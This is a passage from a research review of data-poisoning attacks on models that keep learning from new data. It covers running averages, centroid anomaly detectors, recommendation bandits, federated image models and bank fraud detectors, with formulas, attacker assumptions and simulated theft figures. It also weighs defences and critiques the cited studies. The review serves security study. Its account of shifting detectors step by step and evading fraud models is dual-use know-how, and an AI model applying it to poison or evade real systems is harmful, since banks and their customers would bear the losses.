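| No attack | 0 | 1.00 | 40 |
| Greedy | 0.18 | 1.18 | 33 |
| Planning ahead | 1.67 | 2.67 | 3.9 |

### Planning again at every step, or learning a rule once

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to plan without knowing the future. Model predictive control, a method that engineers use in chemical plants and cars, makes a new plan for every record:

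1. The attacker stores the records seen so far.
2. From these, the attacker draws an imaginary sequence of the next records, 100 of them in the synthetic experiment.
3. Using the model's update rule, the attacker calculates the alterations that would give the lowest total cost if those records really came.
4. The attacker makes only the first of these alterations, to the record that has actually arrived.
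5. When the next record arrives, the attacker adds it to the store and plans again.

An imagined sequence of future records will not match the real one, but the attacker only has to follow each plan for one step. In experiments, imagining one sequence per step was enough.

The alternative was deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from repeated trials. This version trains two neural networks, an actor and a critic, on simulated attacks. The actor takes the current model and the incoming record and outputs an altered record. The critic estimates the total future penalty from making that alteration. After each simulated step, training moves the critic's estimate towards the penalty just incurred plus its own estimate for the next state, and moves the actor towards alterations with lower estimated penalties. Once the attack starts, the actor needs no further training.

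In the synthetic experiment, the learned rule did almost as well as planning at every step, with a cost of 1,267 against 1,265. The other experiments used ten streams from real datasets, including breast cancer records, sonar signals and handwritten digits. None contained payments, clicks or stock prices. Five streams were used to train a logistic model and five to train a clustering model, and both planning methods received 1,000 records in advance.

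On seven of the ten streams, model predictive control planned 80 records ahead and matched the attacker who knew the future records. On the other three, it planned only 20 ahead to stay within the 24-hour computing limit, and the learned rule outperformed it. In the running-average example, planning 20 records ahead captures only a third of an alteration's lasting benefit, compared with four-fifths at 80 records.

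On several streams, the planning attackers had higher costs over the first 50 records than an attacker who did nothing, but made up the difference later. An operator might therefore be most likely to notice such an attack near its beginning, when the alterations are largest.

### What ignorance of the data can cost the attacker

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attacker can lose by planning with an estimated distribution of records in place of the true one. The extra cost is at most

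γCε / (1 − γ)²

where C is the highest possible cost of one step and ε measures how far the estimate is from the truth. It is the absolute difference between the two distributions, summed over all possible records, so it runs from 0 for a perfect estimate to 2 for one with no overlap. If the data come from a finite set of possible records, the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of records observed, so four times as many observations halve it.

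With γ = 0.99, however, the bound is 9,900Cε, while the total cost of even the worst attack cannot exceed 100C, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.01. For a source with 1,000 distinct records, the paper's formula would require nearly 14 million observations to guarantee an ε that small with 95 percent confidence. The attackers in the experiments did well with 1,000 observations, so the claim that ignorance barely hinders the attacker rests on the experiments, which had no drift.

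### Which attackers could exist outside the laboratory

A customer of a bank or a shop cannot read the model's parameters, see everyone's records or alter what other people submit. The attackers in both studies could alter other people's records, and they also needed to know the model. Zhang's attacker would not have to read the weights at each step, because someone who knows the initial model, the update rule and every record can calculate them. If records were missing, the calculated weights would diverge from the real ones. The learned rule can in principle work without the update formula, but its input still includes the model's current weights.

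Bose and colleagues (2025) assume a more limited attacker, who supplies only a small random share of the stream and cannot alter other people's records. They too treat the attack as a control problem, in which the attacker tries to maximize average damage over an unlimited time.

The researchers derived an upper limit on the average damage any such attacker could do. Their method assigns a bounded score to every possible state of the model and, at each step, adds the current damage to the expected change in the score. Over a long time the changes in the score average out to zero, so the average damage cannot exceed the largest possible value of this sum. Every choice of bounded score gives a valid limit, and the researchers searched for one that gives a low limit. In their image tests, three simple attacks always did less damage than the limit, which leaves open how close a better attack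 could come.

#### Attackers who see only their own records

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker with fewer of these powers. The targets were image classifiers that adjust their weights to each incoming batch of unlabelled images. The attacker knew the architecture and the initial weights, which is plausible if the operator started from a published model, but could not see the current weights or other users' images. The attacker trained a surrogate model to match the real model's predictions on the attacker's own images, and kept updating it as the real model changed.

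The surrogate was nearly as useful as full access. On small pictures with artificial noise and blur, three adaptation methods misclassified an average of 18.9 percent of other users' images without an attack. With one type of poisoned image, the error depended on the model the attacker had used to design it:

| Model used to design the poisoned images | Average error |
|---|---|
| Initial model, never updated | 27.7% |
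| Surrogate, updated during the attack | 42.0% |
| The real current model | 45.5% |

Su and colleagues nevertheless concluded that adapting models are more robust than earlier studies had claimed. The strongest attack raised the error of one simple adaptation method from 19.7 to 73.9 percent. But a more cautious method, which averages its weights over time, had an error of 16.5 percent, and no attack raised it above 18.3 percent when the poison was spread evenly over the stream. The surrogate also depended on the real model returning a probability for every possible answer. A thief learns only whether a payment went through, and would need many more attempts to build an equally good surrogate.

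*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reports a similar comparison for models that adapt on separate devices and regularly combine their updates. Full access made the attack stronger, but a surrogate model was still effective, and combining updates more often increased the damage in both cases. An attacker may not need to control timing. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), a small share of poisoned images still reduced performance significantly when they appeared at random positions in the stream that the attacker could not choose.

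#### Attackers who can only add records

In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker cannot alter genuine records and can only add a limited number of fake ones with permitted values. They attacked bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options, such as films to recommend, and learn from the response. A common version adds a bonus to each film's average rating and picks the film with the highest total. The bonus is larger for films with few ratings, so that every film gets a chance.

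An attacker who wants to promote one film waits until each competitor has a certain number of ratings, then submits enough of the lowest possible ratings to push the competitor's average below the promoted film's. For example, it takes 692 ratings of zero to lower the average of a film with 346 ratings from 0.6 to 0.2. The algorithm then stops recommending the competitor, so honest viewers no longer submit ratings that could correct the fake ones. Incremental updating does not repair the damage here because the poisoned model's recommendations determine which new ratings it receives.

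The researchers used real average ratings to simulate viewers of ten films, then submitted fake ratings to promote the least popular film. Over a million records, the algorithm chose that film 99.68 percent of the time. When they submitted the same fake ratings at random times, it did so only 0.02 percent of the time. Sending the ratings in batches of at most ten, with pauses in between, worked as well as sending them together.

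To time the ratings this precisely, the attacker must know how many ratings each film has and their average. Only some websites display these figures. Zeng, He and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm had no filter for suspicious ratings and did not model individual users. If honest viewers kept rating films without being prompted by a recommendation, the attacker might have to keep adding fake ratings in proportion to the total traffic.

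*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) shows theoretically that a model learning a series of tasks converges if a defence checks each task against others and the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total. The lack of such a check may help explain why the bandit attack succeeded even though its number of fake ratings grew more slowly than the total number of records.

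#### Attackers who watch everything but know no parameters

Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, reduced the attacker's knowledge but not its access. Their target also chooses among options, but uses a neural network and information about each option. The attacker sees this information and the algorithm's choices, but not the algorithm's parameters or the responses it learns from. The attacker builds a surrogate model by inferring from the choices which outcomes the algorithm seems to favor, and regularly retrains it on recent observations because the algorithm keeps changing.

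The attacker can make only a limited number of attacks, so it picks moments when success seems likely, the damage would be large and the altered input would look normal. On three datasets, including Yelp restaurant reviews and film ratings, the algorithm lost up to 2.8 times as much reward as under earlier attack methods. But the attacker has to intercept and alter inputs between the users and the algorithm, which someone with only an ordinary account can't do.

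The requirements of the main attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Records the attacker sees | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) | Full | All, including future ones | Up to K records, whoever made them |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | Current weights, usually also the update rule | All so far | Every record as it arrives |
| Su and colleagues (2024) | Architecture, initial weights and answers to own images | Only the attacker's own | Only the attacker's own |
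| Bose and colleagues (2025) | Full, including past weights | No restriction | A small random share of records |
| Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) | Type of algorithm, rating counts and averages | Ratings of every option, at least in total | Adds fake records |
| Telikani and Gandomi (2026) | Only its choices | All inputs | Inputs at selected moments |

Two further studies assume attackers with little access. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025), the attacker has the data for only one task in a series and no access to the trained model. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) describes an attack on a malware detector whose operator keeps collecting new program files for training. The attacker uses public files and a surrogate model to make malicious programs that look harmless, then submits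 them and relies on the operator's own system to label them. This attacker is similar to the thief with an undetected payment. The attacker must know roughly which features of a file the detector uses. The new files join a stored training set, so the attack applies to retraining. An incrementally updated detector might respond differently.

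## How small accepted changes accumulate

An operator can limit how far any single record moves the model by refusing to learn from records that look unusual. But "unusual" normally means far from what the model has learned so far, and every accepted record changes what it has learned. An attacker who repeatedly submits records near one edge of the accepted range therefore gradually shifts the range in that direction.

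### A detector that learns only from what it accepts

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far such an attack can get. The target is an anomaly detector, which guards a web server by flagging requests unlike the ones it has learned from. It stores the average of those learned requests, called the centre, and a radius r. If a new request lies within r of the centre, the detector lets it through and updates the centre incrementally. Otherwise it rejects the request and learns nothing from it.

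The attacker wants the detector to accept one malicious request, A, that lies outside the radius. They can send new requests but cannot change old ones, and they always know where the centre is. The researchers justify this last assumption by noting that someone who can watch the server's traffic can calculate nearly the same centre. A longer journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012), also assumes that the detector starts from clean data and that the radius stays fixed. In practice an operator usually sets the radius by hand after looking at false alarms, and a radius learned from the data would give the attacker something else to poison.

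If a new record has a weight of 1/m in the average, it moves the centre by 1/m of its distance from the centre. An accepted record is at most r away, so it can move the centre by at most r/m. The attacker therefore does best to place the record on the edge of the accepted region, on the straight line from the centre to A. The region then shifts slightly towards A, and the attacker places the next record on the new edge.

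Each of these records passes the same test by the same margin. But once the centre has moved three radii, the attacker is sending records that the original detector would have rejected, because they lie almost four radii from where the centre started.

### Keeping everything or forgetting

How quickly the centre moves depends on whether the detector discards old records. Let n be the number of clean records at the start, i the number of attack records, and D the distance the centre has moved, in radii. For now, suppose the attacker sends all new records.

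If the detector keeps its whole history, the first attack record has a weight of 1/(n + 1), the second 1/(n + 2), and so on. The distance is the sum of these weights:

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If the detector gives each new record a constant weight of 1/n, as if it always held n records, every attack record moves the centre equally far:

D = i/n

This second detector uses the same update as the running average described earlier, with η = 1/n. Solving both formulas for i gives the number of attack records required, which is at least n(e^D − 1) with the full history and exactly nD with the fixed window. For n = 100:

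| Distance to move the centre | Full history | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | at least 172 | 100 |
| 2 radii | at least 639 | 200 |
| 3 radii | at least 1,909 | 300 |
| 5 radii | at least 14,742 | 500 |

The full-history figures are minimums because the logarithm slightly overstates the sum of the weights. Adding the weights one by one gives 1,919 records for three radii.

Keeping the full history therefore gives little protection against small shifts but a great deal against large ones, because the number of records an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the centre moves. Nelson and Joseph had already found this in 2006. Kloft and Laskov object that a detector that never discards old records loses its ability to adapt, since each new record counts for less. An operator who needs to follow concept drift has to discard old records, and the number the attacker needs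 then grows only in proportion to the distance. A longer window raises that number (with n = 100,000, moving the centre three radii takes 300,000 records) but slows adaptation to honest changes by the same factor.

Changing which stored record the detector drops did not help much. Kloft and Laskov show that dropping a random record is as insecure on average as the constant weight, and they argue that dropping the oldest is no better. They had more hope for dropping the record most similar to the new one, since this should preserve variety. In simulations with a window of 100 records, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack records, and it moved faster when the data had more features. They then tested this detector on real web requests, with a window of 250 and 20 types of attack on web servers. The attacker never had to replace more than 35 percent of the window, or about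 88 requests.

### When honest records keep arriving

A server on the open internet also receives honest requests, and these pull the centre back. Suppose the attacker sends a share ν of the records and the honest ones average out at the original centre. Once the centre has moved by D, each attack record pushes it 1/n of a radius further, and each honest record pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected distance can never exceed

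ν/(1 − ν)

| Attacker's share of the records | Furthest expected shift |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 radii |
| 10% | 0.11 radii |
| 25% | 0.33 radii |
| 50% | 1 radius |
| 75% | 3 radii |

The limit does not depend on the window length n, although a shorter window lets the attacker reach it sooner. The 300 records moved the centre three radii only because no honest records arrived between them. With honest traffic, the attacker must supply 75 percent of all records to produce the same shift. An attacker who supplies five percent cannot produce it, however long the attack lasts.

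This limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest records, but it accepts fewer of them as the centre moves. The rejected records can no longer pull the centre back, so the attacker's share of the accepted records rises and the attack speeds up. Once the centre has moved more than two radii, the new region does not overlap the old one, and the detector rejects every honest record.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule. The operator monitors the false alarm rate, and if it exceeds a cap α, restores a safe version of the detector and stops updating for a while. The expected shift is then at most

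(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 5 percent and α at 0.5 percent, this comes to 0.058 radii, hardly more than the 0.053 that the simpler formula gives. The rule works because, in this attack, a centre that moves far enough to accept the malicious request also starts to reject legitimate ones, and the attacker can't hide those rejections.

The researchers tested the limits on 2,950 real requests recorded at a German research institute. The 20 types of attack lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so an attacker would need to control between 5.5 and 15 percent of the traffic. For one type, the formula predicted a threshold of 15.2 percent, and in the simulation the attack succeeded with 16 percent of the traffic and failed with 14 percent. The formula is evidently accurate for this detector. All of these attacks needed much smaller shifts than three radii, which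 would be far harder to achieve.

The protection the limit gives in other fields depends on which records go into the average. Five percent of all payments at a large bank is far more than a few accomplices could make. But if a bank kept a separate centre for each customer, the account holder would supply every record in it, and the limit would not apply. With a window of 100 payments and a radius of £100, someone could raise their own "usual" amount by £300 with 300 gradually increasing payments. The limit may well not apply to a product with few ratings in an online shop either, since a few fake accounts could be the majority of its raters.

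### Preparing a model for one bad update

The cap on false alarms works because the damage is visible while the attack is still in progress. Pang and colleagues designed their 2021 accumulative attack to delay visible damage until the last step. In the first phase, the attacker changes the model without noticeably lowering its accuracy. In the second, the model learns from one more batch, called the trigger batch, and fails.

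The attack exploits the way one update changes the model's loss. For a small update, the change in the loss on a set of validation records is approximately

−η (g_val · g_batch)

where g_val is the gradient of the loss on the validation records, g_batch is the gradient on the batch the model is about to learn from, and the dot stands for multiplying the two component by component and adding up the results. In a healthy model the two gradients point in roughly the same direction. The product is positive and the loss falls, which is why learning from new data normally helps.

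With invented numbers, suppose η = 0.1, g_val = (1, 2) and g_batch = (2, 1). The dot product is 4, so the update lowers the loss by about 0.4. Now suppose the attacker has steered the weights to a point where g_val is the same but g_batch is (−30, 5). The dot product is −20, so learning from that batch raises the loss by about 2. The batch may contain the same records in both cases, with only the weights changed, and the model may be equally accurate with either set of weights.

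A greedy attacker takes the weights as they are and alters only the batch about to arrive. Pang's attacker alters the batches before it as well, choosing each alteration so that the resulting update combines two directions:

- the direction in which the unaltered batch would have moved the model, which keeps its accuracy up
- λ times the direction that makes the product for the trigger batch more negative

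A larger λ prepares the model faster but makes the loss of accuracy easier to notice. The attacker also has to know the trigger batch from the start, even if it consists entirely of clean records, because every preparatory step uses that batch's gradient.

#### Altered images and altered updates

Pang and colleagues ran two simulations with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. In both, they trained a neural network on clean images, then updated it incrementally while it was under attack.

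In the first simulation, the attacker altered images. With the largest alteration allowed, a tenth of the brightness range for each pixel, a poisoned batch alone lowered accuracy from 83.38 to 80.52 percent. After a preparatory phase in which the attacker also kept improving the trigger batch, one update lowered accuracy from 81.16 to 70.13 percent. The largest drops in this simulation were about 12 points, but some of them required changing the training program's momentum setting, which an attacker who only supplies data could not do. When the attacker altered only a tenth of the images in each batch, accuracy fell from 81.37 to 75.14 percent.

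The much larger fall mentioned earlier, from 82.09 to 27.66 percent after one clean trigger batch, comes from the second simulation, in which the attacker altered model updates but not images. This simulation imitated federated learning, where several participants each calculate an update from their own data and a server adds the updates together. The server also shortened any combined update that exceeded a fixed length, a step called gradient clipping.

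How the accumulative attack compares with a greedy one depends heavily on that limit. The table gives accuracy after the last update, using the strongest greedy attack at each limit and the λ from the main experiment:

| Longest update the server allows | Greedy attack | Accumulative attack |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10.18% | 21.73% |
| 10 | 70.16% | 27.66% |
| 1 | 83.14% | 69.54% |
| 0.1 | 83.66% | 80.98% |

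With no limit, the greedy attack is more destructive in this experiment, reducing the model to guessing among ten classes, also in one step. The advantage of preparation here is that it gets around a limit on the size of each step. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 survey calls the accumulative attack significantly more destructive than traditional poisoning. Most of Pang and colleagues' results support this, including the simulation with altered images and a test on handwritten digits. In the digits test, the accumulative attack reduced accuracy to 22.49 percent even without a limit, compared with 31.93 percent for the greedy attack. At the settings in the table, a very strict limit nearly stops both attacks, but Pang and colleagues found that clipping also slows learning from clean data.

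An attacker who also poisons the trigger batch can use fewer preparatory updates. In a separate test, accuracy fell to 34.36 percent after 200 preparatory updates and a poisoned trigger batch, compared with 41.71 percent after 500 preparatory updates and a clean trigger batch.

#### Who could carry this out

Pang's attacker has white-box access to the model throughout and, in the federated simulation, also knows the random seeds. With that access, an attacker who controls one participant in a hundred can calculate what the other 99 will send, cancel it out and substitute their own update, provided that the server limits only the combined update. If the server limits each participant separately, the attacker's influence grows only with the number of participants they control.

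The closest real case would be a group of banks that train a shared fraud model and have one dishonest or hacked member. Even that member would normally not see what the others send. Computing time is less of an obstacle. Crafting the altered images took 2.47 seconds per batch, compared with 2.33 seconds for the greedy attack, so an attacker could keep up with a model that updates every few seconds.

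### Why accuracy alone can miss an attack

Pang's preparatory phase changes how the model will respond to its next update, which cannot be seen from its current accuracy. The attack is dangerous where new weights are deployed immediately. An operator who first tested each update on a copy of the model would see the drop in accuracy before users did, but would have to update less often.

Accuracy is also an average over all records, and an attacker may care about only a few of them. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that misses every fraud is still right 99.9 percent of the time. Label delay makes this worse, because a bank can't count a missed fraud as an error until somebody reports it.

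Comparing a model with its older versions can expose poisoning that its current accuracy doesn't show. In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) repeated Pang's attack on CIFAR-10 images and looked for differences between the poisoned images and the clean ones. The current model's answers hardly separated the two groups, but they differed from those of a version saved 20 passes through the data earlier much more on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. The researchers attribute this to the attacker tuning each image to the current weights and ignoring how older weights respond to it.

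They also tried photographs of house numbers, which are legitimate but look nothing like the training data. The age of the saved version affected its disagreement with the current one less for these photographs than for poisoned images. This difference might help an operator tell an attack from unfamiliar data. But a sudden switch to another kind of photograph is a poor test of gradual concept drift, in which an old version is bound to disagree with the current one even about legitimate records.

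Another weakness of accuracy is that it measures only whether answers are right. The main result of *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) is that a model can lose nearly all its confidence without getting any answer wrong, and then fail completely under a slightly stronger attack.

### A threshold when the attacker changes labels

The study uses a teacher-student set-up from statistical physics. The teacher is a fixed rule that supplies the true label for every input. The student is the model, which updates incrementally, using each batch only once. An attacker between them sees the true labels and the student's current weights, and changes labels but never inputs.

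The attacker has a rule of their own that they want the student to learn. For each batch they choose a number a and replace each true label y with a mixture:

(1 − a) × y + a × y*

where y* is the label according to the attacker's rule. With a = 0 the labels stay true, and with a = 1 the student sees only the attacker's labels. Large changes are costly, and a factor C sets how costly. The researchers call 1/C the attack strength.

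If the student is linear and the batches are very large, the long-run result takes only a few lines to derive. A student that keeps seeing the same mixture ends up learning that mixture, so its position between the teacher (0) and the attacker's rule (1) is simply a. Leaving out a common factor, the attacker then pays Ca² for changing the labels and (1 − a)² for the distance that remains. The total is lowest when

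a = 1/(C + 1)

Suppose the attacker wants to reverse every answer. The student's weights at position a are the teacher's weights multiplied by 1 − 2a. Every answer has the correct sign as long as this factor is positive, however small, and every answer is wrong once it is negative. The factor changes sign at a = 0.5, where the attack strength is exactly 1.

| Attack strength | Position between teacher and attacker's rule | Factor on the correct weights | Accuracy |
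|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0% |

At a strength of 0.9, the model's weights have shrunk by 95 percent, but its accuracy is still perfect. The same shrinkage in the toy fraud model would lower the fraud probability for the payment (1, 1) from 0.88 to 0.53. The bank would still block the payment, because 0.53 is above its threshold of 0.5. An operator who recorded only whether each decision was right would miss the change, which is visible in the probabilities.

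#### Batch size and learning rate

Small batches help this attacker. For a batch of P records, the student's average long-run position under the attack the researchers analysed is

1 / (C × P/(P + 2) + 1)

With C = 1, this is 0.75 for single records, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches. When records arrive one at a time, the attacker can change a label a lot if the record would move the model in a useful direction, and very little otherwise. In a large batch, the attacker has to use the same value of *a* for every record. If the attacker can choose a separate change for each label, large batches become just as vulnerable as small ones.

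With small batches the student also fluctuates around its long-run position, so its average accuracy declines gradually as the attack gets stronger instead of dropping suddenly. This might give an operator who updates after every record some warning, although the same attack does more damage than it would with larger batches.

The learning rate mainly affects how fast the student moves. In the linear experiments, each update closed about 2 percent of the remaining gap, so the student covered 95 percent of the distance in roughly 150 updates. Halving the rate would double the number of updates, but the student would end up in about the same place. Kloft and Laskov's window length also mainly affects speed when the attacker controls a fixed share of the records. The teacher-student experiments did not vary the learning rate systematically, so the claim about its effect rests more on the paper's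 equations than on its experiments.

The greedy attack in the teacher-student study performed nearly as well as one that knows all future data, but the greedy attacker in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues achieved almost nothing. Although both attackers look only one update ahead, the one in the teacher-student study multiplies the benefit of that update by a tuned factor, which was about 50 in the linear experiments. This is a simple way to account for the update's lasting effect.

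#### From images to payments, clicks and prices

The researchers tested the theory on synthetic data and on two image tasks, distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s and cats from dogs. They used four kinds of model, from logistic regression to large image networks in which only the last layer was still being trained. In every case, accuracy collapsed once the attack was strong enough, and smaller batches led to more damage. For one of the networks, they could do only one run per setting.

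The threshold is harder to reach if the attacker can change only some of the labels. With very large batches and a share ρ of the labels under the attacker's control, the required strength rises from 1 to 1/ρ. At 5 percent, the required strength is 20, so the attacker would have to replace a true label of +1 with −19. Such a label can be valid for a quantity like a price change, but not for fraud detection, where a payment is either fraudulent or not. An attacker who can only swap one valid label for the other, and who treats all records alike, must control more than half of the labels to reverse the model.

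Accomplices could not completely reverse a bank's fraud model, because they can affect the labels only on their own payments. They could still weaken the model a little, or shift it for one type of payment that few honest customers make. Recommendation comes closer to meeting the theory's conditions, because fake accounts supply their own clicks and could outnumber the honest users of an obscure item. In stock prediction, the attacker would have to move the market price repeatedly, at their own expense.

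The long-run results also assume that the teacher never changes, which rules out concept drift. The researchers list changing data as an open question, and they included no defences. Drift matters most for a model that updates rarely. If each update moved a stock model as little as in these experiments, an attack needing 150 updates would take more than twelve years at twelve updates a year, and the market would have changed many times before the attack finished.

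## Fraud detection

### From a transfer to the next update

A bank transfer reaches the fraud model as a short record of the amount, the time, the recipient's account and the internet connection the order came from. These details reveal little on their own, because a €2,000 transfer may be routine for one customer and alarming for another. The bank therefore calculates further features from the account's history, such as the number of transfers to the same recipient in the past day or the average amount over the past 30 days. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues started with 174 features, most based on account history, and selected a smaller set for each model.

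After that, the transfer goes through these steps:

1. The model scores the transfer, and the bank either executes or blocks it.
2. Investigators check the transfers that the model flagged. They usually have no time for the rest.
3. The bank stores each transfer with a label. It records a confirmed fraud as fraud and everything else as legitimate, unless a customer complains.
4. The model learns from the stored transfers at the next update.

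When the model misses a fraud, the bank doesn't investigate it, so it stores the transaction as legitimate and later trains on it. The missed fraud also changes the account's history immediately. Suppose a customer has made four transfers of €500 in the past 30 days, and a thief's transfer of €900 goes through. A bank would normally leave known frauds out of the customer's average, but it doesn't know about this one, so the average rises from €500 to €580. If the thief then tries to take €1,000, the transfer is €420 above the average instead of €500, so it looks more normal even before the bank updates the model.

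### How label delay prolongs the error

Investigators review the transfers that the model flags, so those get correct labels soonest. A fraud that the model misses stays labelled as legitimate until the customer notices it, which may take weeks or never happen. Correct labels therefore arrive latest for the frauds that would be most useful for training the model.

The model is more likely to learn the wrong label if it is updated often. If a customer complains D days after the fraud and the bank retrains every I days, the chance that the bank retrains before the complaint is D/I, or 100 percent if D is greater than I. For a complaint after five days, that is 36 percent with retraining every two weeks and 71 percent with weekly retraining. A model that updates after every transfer always learns the wrong label before the customer complains.

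When the delay is a month, the wrong label enters the model under either retraining schedule. It stays there for about a month on average, because a longer retraining interval delays the damage and the correction equally.

Full retraining after a complaint uses only the corrected label, but incremental updating can't as easily undo the effect of the wrong one. In the toy model with weights (0.8, 1.2), a disguised payment that the bank recorded as legitimate raised the limit for the next one from £150 to £163 above the customer's usual amount. If the cardholder then complains and the bank trains on the same payment again as fraud, with no other records in between, the limit falls to £143. With the right label from the start, it would have fallen to £133.

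A bank could avoid the problem by waiting to train on a payment until customers have had time to complain. Dasari's 2026 result on the IEEE-CIS fraud data suggests that this delay may do little harm, since an older model did not get consistently worse on later payments. The delay would do more harm if fraudsters suddenly changed tactics. The bank could train on confirmed frauds immediately and hold back only the rest, but then nearly all of its newest training data would be fraud, and the model might learn to treat anything new as suspicious.

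### A simulated attack on six detectors

Paladini and colleagues tested what a thief could gain from this loop, using real transfers from an Italian bank. One dataset has 588,211 transfers from December 2012 to September 2013, and the other has 475,767 from October 2014 to February 2015. The data contained few real frauds, so they generated most of the fraud artificially, which brought its share to about one percent.

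The researchers trained six detectors on the newer data:

- logistic regression, the same type of model as the toy fraud model
- a support vector machine, which also separates fraud from legitimate transfers with a weighted sum
- a small neural network
- a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees
- XGBoost, which adds up small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones
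- an "active learning" system, which combines the random forest with a second model that looks for unusual transfers

In ordinary tests, all six detectors caught more than 90 percent of frauds but raised about four to eight false alarms for every fraud they caught. The researchers deliberately chose detectors that flag transactions readily, because a missed fraud costs a bank more than a false alarm. This choice should make the attack harder.

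Every one or two weeks, the simulated bank added the latest transfers to its dataset and retrained the detector, so none of the results is for an incremental update. A transfer t hours old had a weight of exp(−t/4380), where 4,380 hours is half a year. This favored recent transfers only mildly, since a two-week-old transfer had a weight of 0.93 and a four-month-old one still had 0.51.

#### The attack loop

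In each run, the attacker targeted thirty customers for two months. The attacker could see their past and current transfers and order new ones in their names, as someone can who has infected their computers with banking malware. The attack repeated the same loop:

1. The attacker prepares a transfer and tests it on a surrogate model.
2. If the surrogate accepts it, the attacker submits it to the bank.
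3. If the bank's detector flags it, the bank freezes the account and that customer is safe from then on. Otherwise the money is gone, and the transfer joins the training data as legitimate.
4. The attacker waits for the bank to retrain, then tries to take more.

A white-box attacker had an exact copy of the detector. A grey-box attacker knew the features and the update interval but not the type of model or its training data. A black-box attacker knew none of this.

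Even the black-box attacker had a large advantage, because the surrogate was trained on an older dataset from the same bank. Paladini and colleagues concede that real fraudsters would find such data hard to get. They also note that two datasets from one bank resemble each other, and they did not test the attack with data from elsewhere.

#### Losses and detection

The table gives the losses with retraining every two weeks and no special defence. "Limited knowledge" covers the black-box and grey-box attackers. Each range covers three strategies, from cautious to greedy, and every figure behind it is an average over three runs.

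| Detector | Loss, limited knowledge | Victims for whom the bank caught a fraud | Loss, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €41,995–105,473 | 84–91% | €265,448–347,093 |
| Active learning | €46,622–62,549 | 83–90% | €213,026–327,907 |
| XGBoost | €117,235–264,530 | 62–77% | €362,870–468,046 |
| Support vector machine | €187,034–349,876 | 57–67% | €835,888–1,029,231 |
| Logistic regression | €188,065–388,342 | 53–70% | €362,366–871,092 |
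| Neural network | €217,882–310,000 | 54–80% | €461,355–555,422 |

An attacker with limited knowledge stole between about €1,400 and €12,900 per victim. Losses were this high despite the detection rates because a victim counted as protected if even one transfer was blocked, including when earlier thefts from the same account had succeeded. The median time to detection ranged from under three days to sixteen days.

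The white-box attacker stole up to €34,300 per victim and was never caught, because it submitted only transfers that an exact copy of the detector had already accepted. Knowing the features and the update interval gave the grey-box attacker no consistent advantage over the black-box attacker.

The simulation probably overstates what a thief could take over two months, because it assumes that victims never complain, which in effect makes the label delay unlimited. The researchers justify this by noting that bank staff usually review only the transfers the system flags. But customers also read their statements, and someone missing €10,000 is likely to call the bank.

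#### A very small share of poisoned records

The share of poisoned transfers is easy to misread in the paper's results tables, which list values such as 135.20 percent under a heading that scales them by 10⁻⁴. The actual share is 0.0135 percent. The arithmetic confirms this, since that share gives about 64 successful frauds per run out of 475,767 transfers, at nearly €1,000 each. A share of 1.35 percent would mean more than 6,000 frauds at about €10 each.

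Attackers with limited knowledge committed about 55 to 114 successful frauds per run, or 0.011 to 0.024 percent of all transfers in the data. The white-box attacker committed up to about 203, or 0.043 percent. All of these frauds happened during the last two months of the data, which contain about 170,000 transfers, so they made up a larger share of the transfers in that period, 0.03 to 0.12 percent.

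### Whether retraining helped the thief

Paladini and colleagues attribute the growing thefts to poisoning, but they never ran the same attack against a detector that did not retrain. Their results therefore don't separate poisoning from evasion. The amount stolen rose from week to week, by 21 to 128 percent on average with limited knowledge, but the attacker was deliberately asking for more each time. The bank may have accepted the larger transfers for any of three reasons:

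- The detector had overlooked such transfers from the start, which would be plain evasion.
- Earlier thefts had changed the account's history, so the next one looked less unusual.
- Retraining on the earlier thefts had changed the detector.

Only the third involves poisoned model parameters. To isolate it, the researchers would have needed one run with a frozen detector and another in which the detector retrained but the stolen transfers did not count towards the customer's history.

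Comparing update intervals is a weak substitute for such a test. If retraining were what helped the attacker most, weekly retraining should have led to higher losses than retraining every two weeks, but it generally made no substantial difference. The only exception was the neural network under white-box attack, where losses rose from €461,355–555,422 to €728,843–913,697. The black-box result is the least informative, because that attacker updated the surrogate every two weeks regardless of how often the bank retrained.

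#### Ventura's larger attacks

Ventura's master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (academic year 2021–22), reports different findings. It extends an earlier thesis by Monti, who is also an author of the 2023 paper. Ventura built a more reliable surrogate and attacked eight detectors for up to eight weeks, with fifteen victims per run. The simulated bank again retrained its models every one or two weeks, with the same half-year recency weighting.

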